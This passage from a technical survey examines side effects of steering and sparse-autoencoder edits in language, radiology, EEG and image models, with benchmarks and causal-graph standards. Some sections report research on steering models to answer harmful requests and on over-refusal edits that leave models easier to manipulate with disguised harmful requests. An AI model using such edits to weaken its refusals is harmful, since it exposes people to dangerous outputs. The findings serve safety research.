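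Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for SAEBench, a set of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. They train a mask for cause and isolation together to select which SAE units to copy from Tokyo to Paris. This is more likely to find a selection that works than the linear classifier used in the original benchmark. SAEBench also leaves out the reconstruction error, because restoring it often lowered the combined score by about 0.02. For comparison, training a subspace and a mask together gave a combined score of 0.87, so the model's attributes are fairly separable with enough supervision.

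SAEBench also includes a test closer to the effect matrix, called targeted probe perturbation. It trains a probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, then sets the units most relevant to one class to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy on that class minus the average drop on the others. If zeroing the dentist units lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the others by 2, the score for that class is 18 points. The test does not measure whether strengthening the same units would be as selective as removing them.

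A third test starts with a classifier trained on correlated features. If the training data contains only male professors and female nurses, the classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. Karvonen and colleagues set the SAE units for gender to zero and test the classifier on data with all four combinations of gender and profession. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and a classifier trained on data without the correlation reaches 95%, the edit has closed 60% of the gap between the two classifiers. An edit that also removed information about profession would close less of the gap.

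Good scores on such tests do not necessarily mean that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs for a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs for a randomly initialised copy, and those for the random copy scored better on targeted probe perturbation. They caution against comparing the two, because probes on the random network are less accurate. Papers should at least report probe accuracy alongside selectivity scores.

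### Scores that leave out other concepts

AxBench tests whether an edited model produces a concept and remains usable. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, steer a model towards each of 500 concepts while it follows ordinary instructions. Another language model then gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

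$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, so a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to every question gets nothing.

The score does detect general damage. As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, relevance to the instruction fell steadily for every method. But the score doesn't measure effects on other concepts. If steering towards the bridge also makes the answers more cheerful, or moves every story to San Francisco, the edit can still receive the top score. AxBench includes examples of related but different concepts, such as another sense of the same word, but uses them only to test whether a method can detect a concept, not to test steering.

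One way to account for other concepts is to subtract the edit's effect on them from its effect on the target. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) shows a judge the steered and unsteered answers and asks which emphasises a given value more. The target effect is the share of comparisons the steered answer wins on the intended value, spillover is the share it wins on the other values, and the net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover. For example, a target effect of 80% and spillover of 65% give a net effect of 15 points. If both are 80%, the net effect is zero, because the edit promotes all the values equally and gives no control over any particular one, even though its target effect is high.

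Another approach doesn't need a list of concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) divides the gain in the target's probability by the change in the rest of the model's output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both this ratio and Duan's count of the later SAE units that change can register side effects that nobody thought to look for. Neither identifies which concepts changed, so both are best used alongside an effect matrix. If the total change is large but the edit's row in the matrix shows almost no side effects, that suggests an important concept is missing from the columns.

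### What a fair comparison needs

Even a full matrix can't show whether a side effect is specific to the edited feature, since a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a network. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a correlation of 0.96 across 27 groups of concepts between the length of the steering vector and the KL divergence of the output. A sound test therefore repeats the edit with random vectors of the same length. If the bridge edit changes tourism by 1 and random edits change it by 0.9 on average, most of that change isn't specific to the bridge feature. For clamping, the random vector's length should be $|c - f_i(h)|$ times the length of the decoder vector, so it varies from token to token. Mueller and colleagues report no such control, so the low selectivity in their study may be partly due to general disruption from very strong edits.

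Random directions are an easy comparison because they overlap very little with any feature. A harder comparison is a difference in means computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled, scaled to the same length. It tends to lie along directions in which activations naturally vary, so it is more likely to affect real concepts.

Harder still is a vector for a rival target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares two such vectors and separates what they share from what distinguishes them. If both have length one and their cosine is $c$, their average $s$ and half their difference $d$ satisfy

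$$\lVert s\rVert^2 = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad \lVert d\rVert^2 = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

When two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the part they share has 95% of each vector's squared length. Suppose each vector raises its own framework's score by 3 and the rival framework's score by 2.8. Either vector would look like a success with an effect of 3 if it were tested alone against an unsteered model, but only 0.2 of that effect is specific to the target.

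The edit should also be tested at several strengths, because a single strength may be too weak to cause a side effect or so far above the normal range that the text becomes incoherent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* first finds how strongly it can steer each behaviour without degrading the text, then increases the strength within that range and records the slope of every other behaviour against strength. Slopes use all the measurements, but they can understate a sudden change. For example, a behaviour that changes by 0, 0, 0 and 2 at four increasing strengths has a moderate slope, but a user who steers at the fourth strength gets the full change of 2. Results should therefore include the curves of behaviour against strength as well as the slopes.

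A sweep also lets us compare methods at the same effect on the target. Suppose method A changes the target by 4 and another concept by 2, while method B changes them by 2 and 0.5. If B's side effect grows with the square of its effect on the target, strengthening B until it changes the target by 4 raises its side effect to 2. The methods are then equally selective, although the original measurements made B look twice as selective. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) plots side effects against the target's expression, which allows this comparison, and includes prompting as an alternative to steering. AxBench instead picks the best strength for each method and concept, so the methods may have very different effects on the target. It picks the strength using half of the instructions and reports results on the other half, which prevents the choice from inflating the score.

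Every comparison needs a baseline from the unedited model on the same inputs. If the edit goes through an SAE, a second baseline should pass the activation through the SAE without changing any units, unless the procedure restores the reconstruction error. Running the unedited model twice with different random samples is also useful, because the difference between the two runs shows how large a "side effect" can be without any edit.

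### The same sentence with and without the edit

Language models usually choose each word at random from their predicted probabilities, so two runs differ even if nothing has changed inside the model. Counterfactual generation removes this difference by reusing the random noise. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which writes the choice of token $t$ as

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \big(\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\big)$$

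where $\ell_t(w)$ is the log-probability of token $w$ and each $U_t(w)$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a fixed bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Choosing the highest total in this way selects every token with exactly its predicted probability. All the randomness is now in $U$, so we can save it, edit the model, and generate again with the same noise.

For example, suppose the model gives "city" a probability of 0.5, "bridge" 0.3 and "sea" 0.2, and the noise values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Adding each noise value to the natural log of the probability gives totals of −0.49, −1.10 and −0.71, so the model writes "city", which has the highest total. An edit that raises the score of "bridge" by 0.5 brings its total to −0.60, and the model still writes "city". An edit that raises it by 1 brings the total to −0.10, and the model writes "bridge". Because the noise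 values are the same with and without the edit, the change of word is due entirely to the edit.

Using the same sampling noise for the edited and unedited texts makes small side effects much easier to detect. Suppose 30% of the unedited texts mention San Francisco and 35% of the edited ones do. With 100 independent samples of each, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 percentage points, so the 5-point rise could easily be chance. With shared noise, perhaps 95 of 100 pairs match on whether they mention the city, and the other five all mention it only after the edit, which lowers the standard error to about 2.2 points.

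If we have a sentence but not the noise used to generate it, we can still sample noise consistent with it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) calls this hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position, the observed token must have had the highest total of log-probability and noise. We draw that total from its known distribution, then draw lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the log-probabilities leaves the noise. We draw fresh noise for positions after the end of the observed sentence. Running the unedited model with these noise values reproduces the sentence exactly, and running the edited model with them shows what it would have written given the same noise. Many sets of noise values fit the same sentence, so we should repeat the procedure and look at the range of results.

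The pairs become harder to interpret after the first difference. A changed word alters the context for everything that follows, so later changes may be consequences of that word rather than direct effects of the edit. The noise is also tied to position. If the edited model inserts an extra word, the rest of the sentence shifts by one place and gets different noise, even if its meaning is the same. Comparing next-token probabilities on the original text, as well as the complete sentences, can reduce this problem.

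A deeper limitation is that the Gumbel-max trick is only one way to turn noise into words. Another is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the word at a random point. Both methods give the same probabilities for each model, but they can pair the same original sentence with different edited ones. The choice of method doesn't affect the average rise in mentions of San Francisco, but it can change what the edited model would have written in place of a particular sentence.

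## Side effects found in language and image models

Templeton and colleagues judged the Golden Gate Bridge edit mainly by reading what Claude wrote, a method that shows the intended effect but is likely to miss others. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more systematically, running the same evaluations on 29 SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

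The 29 features all concerned social bias or political ideology. The researchers multiplied each feature's direction by a number, called the steering factor, and added the result to the model's activations while it read the question and answered. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine forms of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

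MMLU accuracy was highest for steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. This consistency suggests that the loss of ability depends more on how much an edit changes the activation than on which concept it targets.

Edits within the safe range still had side effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate on texts about age bias. The rise in gender bias also needs explaining, since awareness of bias might be expected to reduce it. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. It also notes that labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and so may be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the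 output.

The side effect was clearer on the political questions. Over the same range, editing a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while editing a feature specifically about immigration raised that share by only 3.9 points. Anthropic suspects that the concepts are correlated. If the two positions often appear together in the training text, an edit that shifts the model's prediction of the speaker's politics could change both answers.

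Steering either of two features lowered all nine BBQ bias scores. Increasing "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" had a similar effect but may have slightly reduced accuracy. Both features would have low selectivity in an effect matrix with one column per form of bias, but their broad effect is useful to someone who wants a less biased model.

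These results cover 29 features out of millions. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so small effects are uncertain. In a preliminary comparison, prompting the model had on-target and off-target effects similar to those of feature steering. If further tests confirm this, much of the link between abortion and immigration comes from what the model has learned about the two subjects, so using a cleaner feature would not remove it.

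According to a preliminary Anthropic report by Shi and colleagues from November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added a harmful intent to the questions. Steering a single refusal unit downwards raised accuracy to 93%. The report includes no broad evaluation of other behaviours, so the unit's selectivity is unknown.

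### Changing one safety behaviour moves others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across 17 datasets in seven groups, which include harmfulness, hallucination, bias, reasoning and social behaviours such as flattery. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. The targets were to make the models answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They summarised the side effects of each edit as

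$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $P$ contains the datasets outside the target group and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring gives more weight to concentrated changes. If one of four scores changes by 12 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 6, whereas four changes of 3 points give 3. The measure counts improvements as well as harm, and random variation also increases it, because squared errors can't cancel.

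Social behaviours and moral and political judgement had the highest entanglement whichever target the researchers chose. The highest value for any group was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2%. Researchers who test only reasoning or general knowledge can therefore miss most of what their edit changes.

Steering towards answering harmful requests made every model more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Other side effects varied by model. The same steering severely worsened Llama's scores for explicit bias and everyday morality but hardly affected Qwen's. Steering towards less hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

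Siu and colleagues also divided each method's improvement on its target by its entanglement. For harmfulness, this ratio was between 6.0 and 9.4 for affine concept editing, which removes a direction and adds back a constant, but below 0.9 for contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference in means. For hallucination, 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model had ratios below 1, so the typical side effect was larger than the improvement. Four of those 13 ratios were negative because the target behaviour got worse.

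Testing a related behaviour on ordinary inputs can also give false reassurance. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it preserves a behaviour closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it still preserves this related behaviour when the inputs are unusual or adversarial.

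Their main example is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The edit should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples to preserve that behaviour.

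Most of the edits worked. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, steering with the difference in means raised compliance with harmless requests from 68% to 100%. Changes in general ability were not statistically significant, except with one supervised vector that lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The models mostly still refused plainly harmful requests, although one method reduced the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B by 10 points. But all four models became easier to manipulate with prompts that disguise a harmful request. Removing the refusal direction from the steering vector reduced this effect in some models but did not eliminate it.

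Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from one layer of Qwen and found that those for disguised requests lay closer to those for harmless requests, so a push towards compliance affected the disguised requests too. Ordinary tests can miss this because the same push changes a borderline probability much more than one near zero, as the log-odds example in the first section illustrates.

The other example showed a similar pattern. Steering made models rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had memorised. The models could still answer from memory without a text, but irrelevant text misled them more easily. Both examples involve steering one target at a time in models of at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

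Fine-tuning may also affect which behaviours an edit changes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

An aggregate score can hide whether an edit reduces stereotyped answers or only irrelevant ones. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to a stereotyped answer, 40% to a fair answer and 10% to an irrelevant one. Moving eight points to the fair answer raises it to 48%, whether the points come from the stereotyped answer or the irrelevant one. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* hypothesises that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along a few shared directions. This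 would make the directions for unrelated behaviours overlap more.

### Lost accuracy and coherence

Anthropic's safe range applies to single features, but automatic tools often edit several at once. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such tool, Auto Steer, from the company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE units that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each unit. The researchers tried 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions and asked the model to reason before answering. A language model scored behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

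| Model | Measure | No instruction | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour slightly more than prompting did, but accuracy fell by 20 points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. The drop varied widely between behaviours. In the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when steering towards conciseness, 32.2% towards humour and 24.7% towards an educational style, the last being about what random guessing would score on four-option questions.

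Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the edit rather than to the behaviour it produces, such as answering a physics question with a joke, because prompting for the same behaviours did not lower accuracy overall. But the prompted models often changed their behaviour less, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the behaviour. Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect a failure to follow the format, since the researchers counted any response without a properly marked answer as wrong, although such responses were usually incoherent too. They tested only one setting per behaviour, so it is unclear whether a weaker edit would have kept most of the effect while lowering accuracy less.

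*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) varies the strength of its edit and compares the edit with a random vector of the same size. The edit adds a difference-in-means vector to a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make it rely more on supplied text. The table gives the KL divergence between next-token probabilities with and without the edit.

| Strength | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
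|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Random vector | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

At every strength, the random vector disturbed the output more than half as much as the steering vector did. At strength 20, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Neither change was statistically significant, and the random vector had a comparable effect. The model normally answered 31.6% of questions correctly without supplied text. This share stayed about the same up to strength 25, then fell to 28.2% at strength 40.

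### Medical models

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, looked for side effects in full reports, which leave more room for unexpected changes than the one-letter answers of multiple-choice tests. They studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They trained an SAE with 16,384 units on the model's middle layer and selected units with clear labels. They then added each unit's decoder vector at a strength of 10 while the model wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies. A language model compared the edited and unedited reports, and scored changes related to the unit's label separately from all others.

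Off-target changes outnumbered on-target ones. Even the most selective unit produced purely on-target changes in only 11.3% of reports. For several units, more than half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target changes. About 35% of reports did not change.

Some of the extra changes made medical sense. A unit for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) added an effusion to one report and reinterpreted a cloudy area as possible atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue that often accompanies effusions. Other changes had no medical connection to the unit's label. For example, strengthening a unit whose label referred to notifying a doctor of findings by telephone added a pneumothorax (air around the lung) and a second effusion. Bouzid and colleagues report that most off-target changes did not follow from known clinical relationships.

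The count overstates the harm in some cases. Any score above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a change. If the unedited report contained only "no significant change" and the edited one described the lungs in detail, the judge recorded a large off-target effect, even if both were accurate. On-target effects were also impossible to detect when the unedited report already contained the finding.

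Units with strong on-target effects when steered upwards usually also had them when steered downwards, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation for off-target effects was 0.71. Bouzid and colleagues take the on-target correlation as a sign that the features remain roughly linear well below their normal values. We would also expect the off-target correlation if steering some units disrupts the model more than steering others, whether up or down.

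An edit to a medical model can also fail because two concepts are inseparable in its representation. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues studied this in three transformers trained on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. According to Shi and colleagues, Lehn-Schiøler's team ranked SAE units by how well they aligned with a clinical concept. They then set a growing share of the units to their average values in a target group, for example to make abnormal recordings resemble normal ones. They used fixed probes to measure how detectable the target and other concepts remained. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

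The summary score adds up the AUROC gap between the target probe and the other probes as the share of edited units grows, then subtracts the gap from random edits. If an edit lowers the target's AUROC to 0.6 while another concept stays at 0.8, the gap is 0.2. An edit that lowers both to 0.6 leaves no gap, even though it suppresses the target just as strongly. Some concepts could be steered selectively, and others were not encoded at all. The models encoded both age and pathology, but suppressing either one also affected the other.

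Two directions can also be close because the concepts they represent are linked in reality. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.90 between the steering directions for slow brain waves and for N3, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep. Clinicians identify N3 by its slow waves, so an edit that strengthened one without the other would correspond to an impossible recording. In the same model, the share of SAE units that mixed concepts from different domains fell steadily as the dictionary widened. This resembles the feature hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow SAEs.

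### Image classifiers

Side effects are easier to trace in an image classifier when the edit comes just before the output, with no later layers to spread it. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an SAE on the last activation of ResNet-18, a network that sorted pictures into ten classes. Unlike the other edits in this section so far, his are permanent changes to the weights. To suppress or strengthen unit $l$, he rescaled the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects coordinate $j$ of the activation to class $i$:

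$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max\big(0,\; 1 \pm \alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the unit's decoder vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The factor is the same for every class, so the edit also affects any class that uses the same coordinates.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. A less specific feature fired on tower-like shapes in pictures of both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, while strengthening it improved accuracy on petrol pumps. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly after suppression and fell slightly after strengthening.

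Flovik suggests that churches were less vulnerable because the network could also use stained glass and steeples. For example, suppose the tower feature contributes 3 points to the correct class in both kinds of picture. The correct class has a total score of 4 in the petrol pump picture and 12 in the church picture, and the runner-up has 3 in each. Halving the tower's contribution lowers the petrol pump's score to 2.5, so the network now gives the wrong answer, while the church still wins with 10.5. Accuracy alone can therefore make an edit look more selective than it is, since both scores fell by the same amount but only one class lost accuracy.

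If the tower feature contributes −1 to the chain saw score, halving the feature raises that score by 0.5. Flovik interprets this as a spurious negative correlation the network learned, perhaps because towers rarely appear in pictures of chain saws. Side effects on other classes were somewhat larger on the CIFAR-100 dataset, whose 100 classes share more features. The tower experiment covers a single feature in a small network.

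### Erasing concepts from image generators

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise from a random image in many steps. "Erasing" a concept from these models means stopping them from drawing it, whether or not a probe can still detect the concept in the activations. SAE-based methods find the units that fire on a concept, such as horses, and multiply their activations by a negative number while the model runs. Many other methods change the weights instead.

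*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE units reliably locate an object in the image but work poorly for removing it. Strong edits left severe visual artefacts, and weak ones left some of the object. Shi and colleagues report that, at the median strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside their normal distribution, depending on the SAE. Their automatic judge found artefacts in 43.1% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% or 2% for the unedited models.

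Cassano and colleagues then used the same units only to locate the object. They replaced the activation of each flagged patch with one from an unflagged part of the same image, which reduced the artefact rate of one published method from 57% to 16.3%. Both versions used the same SAE to find the object, so most of that method's damage came from pushing activations to unusual values. The usual benchmark can overlook such damage because it checks whether a classifier still recognises the objects and styles that should remain, and a classifier can still recognise a dog with distorted fur.

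Other benchmarks test whether erasing a concept damages particular related concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "red car" also affected pictures of a red bus, while erasing "car" could leave "red car" intact. Its benchmark also tests for attribute leakage, in which an attribute of the erased object appears elsewhere in the picture. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests visually similar and semantically related concepts and finds that most erasure techniques distort some of them. Both results are consistent with the proof in the section on erasure that perfectly removing a concept can conflict with perfectly preserving the concepts entangled with it.

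Images alone can't show whether a concept is gone or merely suppressed. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) therefore uses an SAE trained on the original model to compare SAE features before and after erasure. It then tests whether directions from the original model can bring the concept back, and compares the results with matched controls.

### Three kinds of side effect

The findings fall into three groups, although the line between the last two depends on what one knows about the concepts.

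| Side effect | Examples |
|---|---|
| Loss of general ability | Lower MMLU accuracy in Claude 3 Sonnet beyond the safe range; incoherent answers with Auto Steer; artefacts in diffusion models |
| Change in a related concept | Atelectasis with pleural effusion; pathology with age in EEG models; red buses with red cars; refusal of disguised harmful requests with over-refusal |
| Change in a seemingly unrelated concept | Age bias with gender bias awareness; political views with hallucination; pneumothorax with telephone notifications; chain saws with towers |

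Loss of general ability depends heavily on the strength of the edit. It appears when edits push activations outside their normal range, and random vectors can cause much of the same disturbance. This is probably the easiest kind of side effect to control, because researchers can measure it with ordinary benchmarks and reduce the edit's strength until the loss is acceptable.

Changes in related concepts are harder to avoid because they occur at edit strengths that don't lower benchmark scores. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) traces such effects in language models to subspaces that several behaviours share. Weakening the edit would shrink both the target effect and the side effect, so the ratio between them might hardly improve. Some of these changes are also desirable, as with the slow waves in deep sleep.

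A seemingly unrelated change may come from a relationship that nobody considered. Gender bias and age bias are largely separate subjects, but many BBQ questions are deliberately ambiguous, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. An edit that made the model more likely to guess could therefore raise both bias scores. Researchers could test this by counting how often the steered model declines to choose.

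Some apparent side effects may also be due to chance. Anthropic's 29 features and nine forms of bias make 261 combinations, so about 13 would pass a 5% significance test even if no feature had any effect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the original and edited models' responses and limits such false positives by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are due to chance. A simpler safeguard is to search for surprising changes on one set of questions and confirm them on another.

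## What a dependency graph predicts for an edit

A doctor who learns that a patient has a pleural effusion will also think atelectasis more likely, so a radiology model that mentions both after an edit for effusion may be correct. Once we decide what the edit is supposed to mean, we can use a Bayesian network to calculate how much the probability of atelectasis should change.

### A cause with two effects

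A Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows between the nodes, which never form a loop. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing into it. As Moran and Aragam (2026) explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, the graph describes a set of variables correctly if their joint probability is a product with one term per variable:

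$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_j P(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j)$$

Take restaurant reviews as an example. Let $X$ be + if the reviewer enjoyed the meal and − if not, with even odds. $Y_1$ is + if the review praises the food, and $Y_2$ is + if it recommends the restaurant. Each matches $X$ with probability 0.8, and the only arrows run from $X$ to $Y_1$ and from $X$ to $Y_2$, so

$$P(x,y_1,y_2)=P(x)\,P(y_1\mid x)\,P(y_2\mid x)$$

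Suppose we read a review that praises the food. Four of the eight combinations are still possible:

| Enjoyed the meal | Recommends | Probability, together with praise |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| No | No | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

These rows add up to 0.5, and the two of these rows with a recommendation add up to 0.34. Conditioning on praise, which means observing it, therefore raises the probability of a recommendation from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

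Suppose an editor inserts praise into every review without reading it. This is an intervention, written do($Y_1$ = +). Moran and Aragam compare an intervention to deleting the arrows into the variable. The other terms in the product don't change, which leaves $P(x)\,P(y_2\mid x)$. The probability of a recommendation is still 0.5, because the editor has not changed anybody's opinion of the meal. If we make sure that everyone enjoys the meal, do($X$ = +), the probability rises to 0.8. Observing $X$ = + gives the same answer, since no arrows point into $X$.

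Once we know whether a reviewer enjoyed the meal ($X$), knowing whether they praise the food ($Y_1$) doesn't help us predict whether they recommend the restaurant ($Y_2$). Among reviewers who enjoyed the meal, the share who recommend the restaurant is 0.32/0.40 = 80% for those who praise the food and 0.08/0.10 = 80% for those who don't. Statisticians say that $X$ screens off $Y_1$ from $Y_2$.

The network also gives predictions for weaker edits, which make a concept more likely without making it certain. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), who train small transformers on the same kind of graph in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, state the relationship in log-odds. In probabilities it becomes

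$$P(Y_2=+)-\tfrac12=(2p-1)\left(P(X=+)-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a match. With $p = 0.8$, the distance from even odds shrinks by a factor of 0.6 along the arrow. An edit that raises the network's belief in an enjoyable meal to 0.9 should therefore raise the recommendation to 0.74.

### Three standards for an edit

We can judge an edit by three standards. The isolation standard requires it to change only its target. The intervention standard requires it to change only the target and the target's effects. The observation standard requires it to change every correlated concept as observing the target would. The table gives the probability of + that each standard requires for the other two variables. Without an edit, both probabilities are 0.5.

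| Standard | After setting $Y_1$ = + | After setting $X$ = + |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | $X$: 0.5, $Y_2$: 0.5 | $Y_1$: 0.5, $Y_2$: 0.5 |
| Intervention | $X$: 0.5, $Y_2$: 0.5 | $Y_1$: 0.8, $Y_2$: 0.8 |
| Observation | $X$: 0.8, $Y_2$: 0.68 | $Y_1$: 0.8, $Y_2$: 0.8 |

An edit to the praise concept that moves the recommendation to 0.68 meets the observation standard exactly but misses the other two by 18 percentage points. An edit to enjoyment that leaves the recommendation at 0.5 meets the isolation standard but fails the other two. Whether a side effect counts as an error therefore depends on the chosen standard.

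Neither column distinguishes all three standards. We need a target with both a cause and an effect to do that. Suppose restaurants tend to quote praise in their advertisements, which adds a fourth variable, quotation, that depends on $Y_1$ and matches it with probability 0.8. After we set $Y_1$ = +, isolation requires a probability of 0.5 for both enjoyment and quotation, intervention requires 0.5 for enjoyment and 0.8 for quotation, and observation requires 0.8 for both.

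Many existing scores have a standard built into them. For instance, if an edit moves Paris to Japan, RAVEL's isolation score counts a change of continent to Asia as an error, although the intervention standard would require it. The selectivity ratio of Mueller and colleagues also rewards isolation. Suppose an edit raises praise from 0.5 to 0.8, and enjoyment rises to 0.68 and the recommendation to 0.61. Those last two values are exactly what the observation standard requires, but the selectivity is only about 1.2, because the log-odds change by 1.39, 0.75 and 0.44.

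The right standard depends on the purpose. Observation suits generating natural text about the bridge, isolation suits studying the bridge feature by itself, and intervention suits asking what would follow if a fact about the world were different.

The predicted effect of an edit also depends on the text being edited. In a review without praise, the probability of a recommendation is 0.32. Adding praise to that review doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, so the probability should stay at 0.32 rather than rise to the 0.5 that do($Y_1$ = +) gives for reviews in general. A test of the intervention standard on individual texts therefore has to compare each text with its unedited version.

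### Women with moustaches

Pictures make the difference between observing and intervening easy to see. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) splits the generator into two parts. The first produces labels such as "male" and "moustache" in the order of a causal graph, computing each label from its parents in the graph and random noise. The second turns the labels into a face.

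They trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 42% of the faces are labeled "male" and essentially no woman has a moustache. Their graph has an arrow from "male" to "moustache". To condition on a moustache, they kept only the generated labels that included one, and the pictures showed men. To intervene, they set the moustache label to 1 and left "male" at its usual 42%, and the pictures also showed women with moustaches. The generator could produce this combination, which was essentially absent from its training data, only when training had not gone on too long.

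These women are errors under the observation standard but required under the intervention standard. When gender is set to female, a correct intervention removes the moustaches, since they are an effect of gender in this graph, while isolation would keep them at their original rate. Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that a generator with no arrows between its labels would also keep them at that rate.

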